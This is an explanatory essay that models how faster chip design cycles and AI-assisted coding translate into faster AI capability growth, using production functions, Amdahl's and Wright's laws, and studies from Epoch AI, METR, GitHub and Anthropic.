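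Synopsys (2025) reports that AI chip makers now release a chip every 12 months, down from every 18 to 24, and 3DTested describes Nvidia and AMD as both following a yearly schedule. Nvidia's main generations, however, have arrived about every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* dates the A100 to 2020, the H100 to 2022 and the B200, from the Blackwell generation, to 2024. Systems with the next generation, Rubin, began shipping in August 2026. Nvidia keeps to a yearly schedule by releasing improved versions in between, such as the GB300, a stronger Blackwell chip.

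Tesla's nine-month chip design cycle is a target. In a post quoted by Electrek, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said Tesla was "aiming for a 9 month design cycle" for its future chips. In the same post, he called the current design, AI5, "almost done", six months after he had said it was finished.

### When a shorter cycle means faster growth

Suppose a company releases a new generation of chips every two years, and each delivers three times the performance of the last for the same money. Performance then grows by a factor of 1.73 a year, the square root of 3. If the company switches to yearly generations, each 1.7 times as good as the last, it releases chips twice as often, but performance grows at almost the same pace. Over four years, it grows by a factor of 8.4 instead of 9.

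In general, if each generation multiplies performance by g and arrives every T months, then

yearly growth = g^(12/T)

A shorter cycle speeds up growth only if the gain per generation stays above a break-even value. To find it, raise the old gain to the power of the new cycle length divided by the old one. For a company that starts with two-year generations, the values are:

| Old gain every 24 months | Break-even gain at 18 months | At 12 months | At 9 months |
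|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 3 times | 2.28 | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| 4 times | 2.83 | 2.00 | 1.68 |

If each generation still tripled performance after the design cycle shortened from two years to one, annual growth would rise from a factor of 1.73 to a factor of 3. Forecasters who treat a halved cycle as a doubled pace assume this. Tripling performance every year would be hard, because engineers would have half as long to find improvements and might have to use the same manufacturing process for two generations.

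Smaller, more frequent steps give buyers newer chips even when the growth rate stays the same. With two-year generations, the newest chip on sale is one year old on average, and with yearly ones it is six months old. In the example, this makes the chips buyers get about 32% better on average. They gain this only once, when the schedule changes.

Nvidia's recent chips come close to the break-even case. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.76 times as much performance with a GB200 as with an H100, and 2.33 times as much with a GB300. The step from the H100 to the GB200 took about two years, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.33 a year. The GB300 then improved on the GB200 by a factor of 1.32, which is the same pace if that step counts as a year's progress. The GB300 appears in Epoch AI's sales data only two quarters after the GB200, which makes progress look much faster,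 but Rubin then took more than another year. A rate calculated from a single pair of chips therefore depends heavily on which pair is chosen.

### Measured gains in performance

Averages over all the chips sold are steadier. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Even this average grew unevenly, rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. A forecaster looking at 2025 alone could easily have mistaken the arrival of one chip generation for a permanent acceleration.

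The recent 49% annual growth in cost-effectiveness does not show that yearly releases have sped up progress. Epoch AI also calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which works out to the same 49% a year over nine years. Another Epoch AI estimate, measured across chip generations since the early 2010s, finds that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 32% a year. The recent rate is faster than that, but the two figures rest on different methods.

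Energy efficiency has improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be 29% a year. In the overview's example, the B200 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, which is an improvement of about 32% a year.

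These figures count the operations a chip can perform at its theoretical peak, and performance on real work can improve faster. Shan and colleagues credit Rubin systems with 5.4 times the output per megawatt of GB200 systems when running language models, less than two years after the GB200 went on sale. Memory, networking and software all contribute to that gain. Epoch AI's *AI chips* likewise reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A forecaster should therefore not compare a gain in output on real tasks with an older trend in peak operations.

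Better chips account for less than half of the growth in new computing power. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips rose from about $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 3.9. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.6 over the same two years. Together these increased the computing power sold per quarter about tenfold. Faster chip design could increase the gains in performance per dollar, but growth in spending depends on budgets, factories and electricity.

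### Time, effort or units produced

A forecast based on design speed assumes that chips improve because people work on them. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested two rival laws of falling cost on the cost histories of 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. In the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units made doubles.

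For each past year, the researchers fitted each law to the data up to that point and compared its forecasts with what happened later. They also tested several other formulas, including one based only on economies of scale. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast accuracy varied far more between technologies than between laws.

The two laws are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially too. Let cost C fall with time t, and let cumulative production x grow with it:

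C = A·e^(−mt) and x = B·e^(gt)

Eliminating t makes C proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. As long as production grows at a constant rate, both laws fit the history equally well. Yudkowsky ran into the same problem in 2008, when he found that he could not distinguish calendar time from research time using the record.

Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year while production, measured in computing power, grows by a factor of 2.5. The Wright exponent is then about 0.44, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of computing by about 26%. If production growth rose to a factor of 4 a year and stayed there, Wright's law would eventually predict that performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.83 a year, while Moore's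 law would still predict 1.49.

Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies with such a change to decide between the laws. AI chips have since provided one. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. Performance per dollar barely changed during the surge and then rose quickly, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of Wright's law suggests. But three years of data with one change of chip generation are weak evidence. It is also unclear which units to count, since AI chips share their manufacturing processes with phone processors, and manufacturers learn from making both.

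Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law includes design speed as a variable. If engineers finished each chip in half the time but factories made no more of them, both laws would predict that costs fall as before. Under Wright's law, faster design could still have an indirect effect if customers bought more chips because the chips were better. Nagy and colleagues describe cumulative production as a proxy for effort, but they did not directly test hours of research or the number of designs, so their results cannot confirm that faster design produces faster progress. Better evidence would come from a chip maker whose design teams sped up while its output and budget kept growing at the old rate.

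## How much faster coding speeds up research

AI researchers who write code faster still have to choose experiments, wait for results, interpret them and talk to colleagues, and faster coding shortens none of these tasks. How much research speeds up depends on how much of the job is coding and how well extra code can substitute for the other work.

### When code cannot replace other work

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole job when only one part of it gets faster. Let β be the share of working time that went into coding before AI, and let g be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. A job that used to take one day now takes β/g + (1 − β) days, so

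speedup = 1 / (β/g + 1 − β)

If coding took up half the time on a job and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.78 times as fast. Making coding a hundred times as fast raises this only to 1.98, just short of the limit of 2, because at eight times the speed coding already takes up just a ninth of the shortened job.

Anthropic says it has already run into Amdahl's law. As staff merged more code, human review became a bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

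Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Under that assumption, researchers who code half the time would never produce more than twice as much code, because any more would be useless without more of the other work. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so either code can partly replace other work, or much of the extra code does little for research. Code can replace thought, for example, when a researcher runs ten versions of an experiment instead of working out in advance which one is worth running.

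### Two production functions

A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of its inputs. Kwa used two standard ones in July 2026 to estimate researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in merged code. Let Y be research output, q_n the quantity of code and q_o the quantity of all other work, each counted as a multiple of its level before AI. The simpler formula is the Cobb-Douglas function:

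Y = q_n^β · q_o^(1−β)

With β = 0.5, doubling the code while other work stays the same multiplies research output by √2, or 1.41. Each further doubling of the code raises output by another 41%. Research output has no ceiling, but it grows much more slowly than code.

The constant-elasticity (CES) function is more general:

Y = [β · q_n^ρ + (1 − β) · q_o^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work. When σ is 0, code can't replace any other work, and output equals whichever input is scarcer. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, the two inputs are good substitutes. Kwa compares strong complements to left and right shoes, and close substitutes to butter and margarine.

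Researchers can also move hours between tasks when coding gets faster. If code replaces other work well, they gain by coding more, and if it replaces other work badly, they should spend the freed hours elsewhere. Suppose they always divide their time so as to get the most research done, and AI helps only with code. Their uplift U is then

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, U approaches g^β.

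### From eight times the code to 2.83 times the research

Kwa starts from M, the factor by which code output has risen, which is 8 at Anthropic. He sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Under Cobb-Douglas, researchers keep spending half their time on code however fast coding gets. Eight times the code therefore means that coding is eight times as fast, and

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

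For other values of σ, the hours shift and M no longer equals g. The new share of time spent coding is β · g^(σ−1) / U^(σ−1). Code output rises by the coding speedup times the change in coding hours, so

M = g × (new share / β) = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Given M and σ, this equation and the one for U determine both g and U. We can solve the case σ = 2 by hand. Here U = (g + 1)/2 and g²/U must equal 8, so g² = 4g + 4. This gives g = 4.83 and U = 2.91. In this case, researchers write code less than five times as fast as before but spend 83% of their time on it.

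The first four columns of the table give Kwa's results. The last column applies the formula for U to a case where a forecaster knows that coding is eight times as fast but not how much code people produce.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if code output rose 8 times | Uplift if coding speed rose 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – | 1.78 |
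| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the estimate from code output moves only from 2.75 to 2.91, while the estimate from coding speed more than doubles. Kwa therefore recommends starting from code output. Unlike coding speed, code output gives some information about how much researchers valued more code, because it reflects what they did with the time they saved.

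The estimate is so stable because two effects nearly cancel when M is close to 8. For σ near 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

Δ ln U ≈ β(1 − β) · [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] · (σ − 1)

The negative term appears because a higher σ shifts more hours into coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to explain the same code output. The positive term reflects that, for a given speedup, more of the gain carries over to research when σ is higher. The two terms cancel when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.39. At M = 8 the bracket is 0.08, and raising σ by one changes the uplift by only about 2%.

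This stability happens to hold at Anthropic's figure and won't last if code output keeps growing. With 20 times the code, the same equations give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2. Kwa thought output might have passed ten times the old level by the end of June 2026.

The coincidence also doesn't reduce the uncertainty about β. If researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, the Cobb-Douglas estimate is the cube root of 8, or 2. If they spent 70%, it is 4.3. Kwa says he is quite uncertain about β and fixed it for simplicity. Knowing what share of their time researchers spent coding in 2024 would help a forecaster using his method more than a precise estimate of σ would.

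Kwa also uses the table in reverse, to estimate σ. If σ were 0.3, coding would have become 114 times as fast and Anthropic's researchers would now spend 3.5% of their time on it. He finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. A record of how staff divide their hours could narrow the range further, since a σ near 1 would be likely if they still spent about half their time coding. But the argument assumes that people write extra code only when it is the best use of their time.

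### Objections to the estimate

The basic calculation treats every line of code as equally valuable, but AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for a single plot, more than high-stakes code, such as the code that controls a large training run. Kwa models this by making the speedup on high-stakes code the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so an 8x speedup on low-stakes code goes with a 2x speedup on high-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, producing eight times as much code implies speedups of about 23x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code, and the uplift falls to 2.49. Raising the low-stakes share from 30% to 90% lowers the uplift from 2.66 to 2.33.

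Correcting for wordier code lowers the estimate further. Kwa's rough correction leaves about 4.4 times as much code and gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. The two ends of the confidence interval for wordiness would give uplifts of about 2.6 and 1.8 under the simple Cobb-Douglas formula.

Researchers may also use AI to write code that does new things but hardly advances their research. At METR, Kwa has seen people build a visualizer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

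The production function already allows for some of this, because each extra unit of code adds less than the one before. Kwa also argues that such code must have some value. If AI makes a tool 25 times as fast to write and a sensible researcher finds it barely worth writing, then an hour of hand-coding on that tool would be worth about a twenty-fifth of an hour on core code. This argument fails if researchers write code for other reasons, such as fun, convenience or encouragement from their employer. Kwa expects the distortion to grow as AI gets faster, whereas wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor.

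Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's 2025 trial, is one of the colleagues who think Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but gives these objections more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates that Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worries that Anthropic's count includes people who build products, and Kwa accepts that research would gain less if the speedup were concentrated in jobs outside research.

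The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the job. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Part of that work is choosing what to do next, and Anthropic has some evidence about how well AI does this. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude chose a wrong direction, and asked several models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers who could tell the two kinds of moments apart would benefit a lot, but doing so also takes judgment.

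Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 seems defensible to me, but I think it should come with a range. With his own adjustments and Rush's, the estimate varies from about 1.6 to 3.2, even with β unchanged.

### Where the gains disappear

Outside the AI laboratories, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked code from writing to release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts most open-source software. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared the two over the following 30 weeks.

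The study covered autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside a person; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the estimated gains at each stage. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, a repository holds one project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Stage | Autocomplete alone | Agents working alongside a person | All three kinds of tool together |
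|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up gains that the researchers estimated separately, so no single group of developers showed all of them at once. It also slightly overstates the drop before release, because the 1.3 figure includes nothing for agents that work alone. These agents cannot publish a release themselves, and the researchers could not isolate any indirect contribution. The middle column avoids this problem and shows much the same pattern.

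Longer code could partly explain why lines rose more than files, but it can't easily explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Smaller commits don't explain that gap either, because developers did not start splitting their work into smaller pieces. People might take up new tools when they are about to be busy, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub's paid plan had no lasting rise in commits, while new users of Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more. Busy periods could therefore explain some, but not most, of the gain attributed to AI.

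The developers who used agents alongside their own work produced 8.4 times as many lines of code as before, close to Anthropic's figure of eight. Kwa's simple formula would give them an uplift of 2.9, yet they opened 1.65 times as many pull requests and published 1.2 times as many releases. Neither count measures research, a release may contain more than it used to, and many of these developers work on small public projects with no deadline. Still, the comparison shows that people can write eight times as much code without getting 2.9 times as much done.

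Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of CES functions. At each stage, a developer combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, for example by reviewing code or deciding when a version is ready. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ · A^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ)

where θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output and ρ depends on σ as before. They fitted the chain to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

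With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would increase the number of files changed by only 59% and the number of releases, at the fifth step, by about 9%. Developers with agents did better than that, which fits the researchers' view that agents also help at later stages by preparing commits and pull requests. The researchers expect the gap between code and shipped software to narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages.

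An elasticity of 0.25 is half the minimum that Kwa inferred for Anthropic. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since Kwa lets researchers move their hours between tasks and the GitHub model holds human effort fixed at each stage. The difference still matters, because with an elasticity of 0.25, Kwa's equations imply that coding at Anthropic is about 270 times as fast as before and takes up 1.5% of researchers' time, which is implausible. Either code replaces other work more easily in AI research than in public software projects, or many of Anthropic's extra lines contribute little. The GitHub data make the second explanation more credible, because lines of code rose just as steeply there while output at later stages rose far less.

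Even finished software may go unused. By April 2026, about 100,000 new apps a month were appearing in Apple's App Store, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 before agents spread. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and neither did downloads of new apps and extensions in Google's stores. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people need more time to discover them. Discovery should matter less inside an AI laboratory, where the people who write a research tool often use it themselves.

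Code can also pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model a real bug report and runs automated tests on its fix. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR corrected for that strictness, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

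Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the bug. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but had the same chance of satisfying a maintainer only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. METR is more confident that there is a large gap than it is in the exact times, because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

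Rejected changes slow research because someone still has to review them. Suppose a change used to take two hours to write and one to review. If AI writes it instantly and every change is good, a person can finish three times as many changes in the same time. If half the changes fail review and AI has to try again, each finished change needs two reviews on average, so the person finishes only 1.5 times as many.

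Each model in the study had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by May 2026. Anthropic is judging its own product, but if it is right, fewer reviews now end in rejection. Reviews still take time, though, and each person at Anthropic has far more code to review than before.

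## How much faster research speeds up capability growth

Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic is 2.5, but capabilities will not grow 2.5 times as fast as a result. Part of the growth comes from larger training runs, researchers need chips to test new methods, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

### The share that comes from algorithms

Counted in doublings per year, the growth of effective compute is the growth of training compute plus the growth of efficiency from better methods. Let s be the share of that sum that came from algorithmic progress in the baseline period. If algorithmic progress becomes a times as fast while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, effective compute grows

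s·a + (1 − s)

times as fast as before. For the total to double, this has to equal 2, which gives

a = (1 + s)/s

If algorithms supply half of the growth, algorithmic progress has to run 3 times as fast to double total growth. If they supply two thirds, it has to run 2.5 times as fast. A slowdown in chip purchases would increase the speedup required. If training compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress at s = 2/3 would have to run 1.5 times as fast to keep total growth at its old pace.

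To estimate s, a forecaster needs to know how fast methods have been improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. It then added training compute data to separate the gains that came with more compute from those that came with better software. Epoch AI's summary, under the same title, reports that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's records, puts the growth in training compute for notable models at roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. So s = ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 4.3), or 0.55, and doubling the total growth rate through algorithmic progress alone would require that progress to be 2.8 times as fast.

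Other estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. An earlier paper by Ho and other co-authors (2024) found that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, became about three times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and finds a gain of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. This measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. If the first model at some level used far more compute than it needed, the next few will look like large advances in method, so the figure is weak evidence about progress at the frontier.

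The lowest figure comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which trained small models using combinations of the public model recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the experiment left out secret methods and everything after pretraining.

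With training compute growing 4.3-fold a year, these estimates imply the following:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Share s | Speedup of algorithmic progress that doubles the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han) | 0.30 | 4.3 |
| 3 times (the 2024 paper) | 0.43 | 3.3 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| 16 times (MIRI, low) | 0.66 | 2.5 |
| 60 times (MIRI, high) | 0.74 | 2.4 |

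The highest yearly gain is more than thirty times the lowest, but the speedups in the last column differ by less than a factor of two because s depends on logarithms. A forecaster can therefore tolerate considerable uncertainty in the yearly gain.

The share also varies between companies, and it may be high at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released data on the company's models going back to 2023. According to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan gave no number for the share, but if it were 0.9, algorithmic progress would have to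 run only 2.1 times as fast to double the rate of capability growth.

Some apparent algorithmic progress may come from growing compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, widens as models get larger. As compute grows each year, a method like this seems to improve even if nobody works on it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates a way to correct for this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10²⁶, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. The company then trains a smaller version of the 2026 model with only 10²⁵ operations and finds that the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, so the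 gain at constant compute is only 2.5-fold.

In this example, the correction lowers s from 0.52 to 0.40 and raises the speedup needed for a doubling from 2.9 to 3.5. Davidson, who works at the research organization Forethought, expects the bias in companies' own figures to be small, because he guesses that they measure their progress every few months and compute grows little in between. The bias is more of a concern in estimates that compare methods invented many years apart.

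### From researcher uplift to faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a simple rule for how researchers and chips combine. If L is researcher uplift and K is the factor by which compute for experiments rises, algorithmic progress runs

L^0.55 × K^0.45

times as fast. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, like the one Kwa used for code. If researchers become four times as fast and also get four times the compute, algorithmic progress runs four times as fast. If they get no extra compute, it runs only 2.1 times as fast.

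With compute for experiments held fixed, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall progress to algorithms. If the remaining third, which comes from larger training runs, doesn't speed up, then doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to run 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3. Forecasters who use 3.5 as the uplift that doubles overall progress leave out the contribution of training runs.

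Under the same rule, Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift at Anthropic would make algorithmic progress 1.66 times as fast and overall progress 1.44 times as fast. Uplifts from 1.6 to 3.2, the range that covers Kwa's and Rush's adjustments, would make overall progress between 1.2 and 1.6 times as fast. An eightfold rise in merged code therefore corresponds to capability growth that is about 20% to 60% faster.

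Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds both 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labor. Doubling overall progress would take an uplift of 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7, and 21 with 0.3. As he understands it, the timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires an uplift of about 8. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Mythos Preview that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold figure from its staff poll, a doubling would need an uplift of about 40, which implies a labor exponent of only 0.25. Greenblatt thinks an uplift of 40 would do much more than double progress, and he asks Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

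Cotra reasons in the other direction. She starts from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and asks how much faster the researchers must be. Because training compute did not grow any faster, she infers that algorithmic progress must be running about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain. She treats labor and experiment compute as equally important, which gives each an exponent of one half, so the uplift must be the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9. She then raises the figure to about 10 because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

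Greenblatt's 5.3 falls within Cotra's range of 4 to 9. Her exponent is slightly lower than his, so a 2.5-fold speedup of algorithmic progress requires an uplift of 6.25 by her method. Most of the gap between 5.3 and 10 arises because Greenblatt calculates the uplift that doubles progress at one moment, explicitly setting diminishing returns aside, while Cotra wants the uplift that keeps progress doubled after several months.

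The required uplift also depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, that speedup requires an uplift of 3.7 instead of 5.3, which is much closer to the top of the range inferred from merged code.

Cotra is somewhat reassured that her estimate of 10 is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff report informally. The match supports her estimate less than it seems to, because changing only the exponents, within a plausible range, can move the result from below 4 to above 20.

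### Why the uplift has to keep growing

Suppose research input, counting both labor and experiment compute, doubled every year before AI made a difference. Let E be the research done per year and I all the research done so far. Returns to research, r, is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when I doubles. Efficiency then grows in proportion to

r × E/I

As long as E and I both double every year, E/I stays constant and efficiency improves at a steady rate. If AI then multiplies E by 2.5 overnight, algorithmic progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. But I also starts to rise faster, so E/I begins to fall.

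If the uplift stays constant, the speedup fades. Algorithmic progress runs 1.7 times as fast as in the baseline period after six months, and 1.4 times as fast after a year. With s = 2/3, the overall speedup drops from 2 to 1.5 and then to 1.3. In the long run, progress returns to its baseline pace, and the laboratory's methods stay about 1.3 years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. A forecaster who sees a constant uplift and projects a constant speedup will therefore predict dates that are too early.

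To keep progress doubled, research input has to grow by 2.5 doublings a year instead of one. If faster researchers supply all the extra growth, Greenblatt's exponent implies the uplift must rise from 5.3 to about 8.5 in three months and 13.6 in six. Cotra's figure of 10 lies between them. If research input had been growing more slowly before, the acceleration would fade more slowly. The value of r does not affect this result, but it becomes decisive once better AI raises the uplift further.

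The best-known measurement of this effect comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compared the growth in chip density with research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as much effort as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

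Kitchen suspected this in 1996, when he argued that Moore's law did not reflect the pace of a fixed group of people. But in the same data, density doubled about 21 times over the period while effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of density. A large increase in research can still produce large gains even when improvements become much harder to find.

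Drug development is a worse case, because parts of the work sped up enormously, yet results per dollar fell. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold. Over part of the same period, chemists became able to make roughly 800 times as many candidate molecules per year, and the cost of screening a library of molecules against a protein fell tenfold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

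Scannell and colleagues offer several explanations. A new drug has to improve on every earlier drug, including cheap ones that already work well. Regulators have become more cautious, and companies have tended to respond to competition by spending more. The explanation most relevant to engineering speed is that companies may have overrated fast screening. A molecule that binds to a protein in a dish may do nothing useful in a patient, so testing more molecules helps little if the test poorly predicts which ones will help patients.

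AI research avoids some of these problems. Testing a training method does not take ten years, as a clinical trial can, and a better model can replace its predecessor at once. Fast tests could still predict the final result poorly, because AI researchers try most ideas on small models and hope that the gains carry over to large ones.

### Whether compute becomes a bottleneck

Greenblatt's rule sets no upper limit on the pace of research, because under it enough labor can always make up for missing compute. Epoch AI has argued that this may be wrong. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch's argument that if labor and compute are complements, an acceleration driven by software lasts only until compute runs short. Epoch knows of no good estimate of how easily labor can replace compute in AI research, so it looks to other parts of the economy.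 The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in American manufacturing was about 0.7.

The table uses a CES function with Greenblatt's weights, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, to show how much the results depend on this elasticity. It holds compute for experiments fixed and sets s to 2/3.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible algorithmic progress | Fastest possible overall progress | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
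|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | impossible |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 1.8 times | impossible |
| 0.7 | 6.4 times | 4.6 times | 8.0 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 5.3 |

If progress has doubled because researchers got faster, the elasticity must be above about 0.53. Davidson (2026) reasons similarly in *Updates from METR report*, arguing that Anthropic's acceleration rules out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse but leaves room for a later bottleneck, which he always considered more plausible. The table supports both points. At an elasticity of 0.7, a doubling needs an uplift of 8 instead of 5.3. Current measurements could easily miss that difference, yet overall progress could never exceed 4.6 times its old pace.

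The test works only if compute for experiments stayed near its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.5 and twice the experiment compute together make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast, which is most of what a doubling requires. An observer who credited all of this to researchers would conclude that compute hardly mattered. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but a company that keeps adding chips would probably not hit one.

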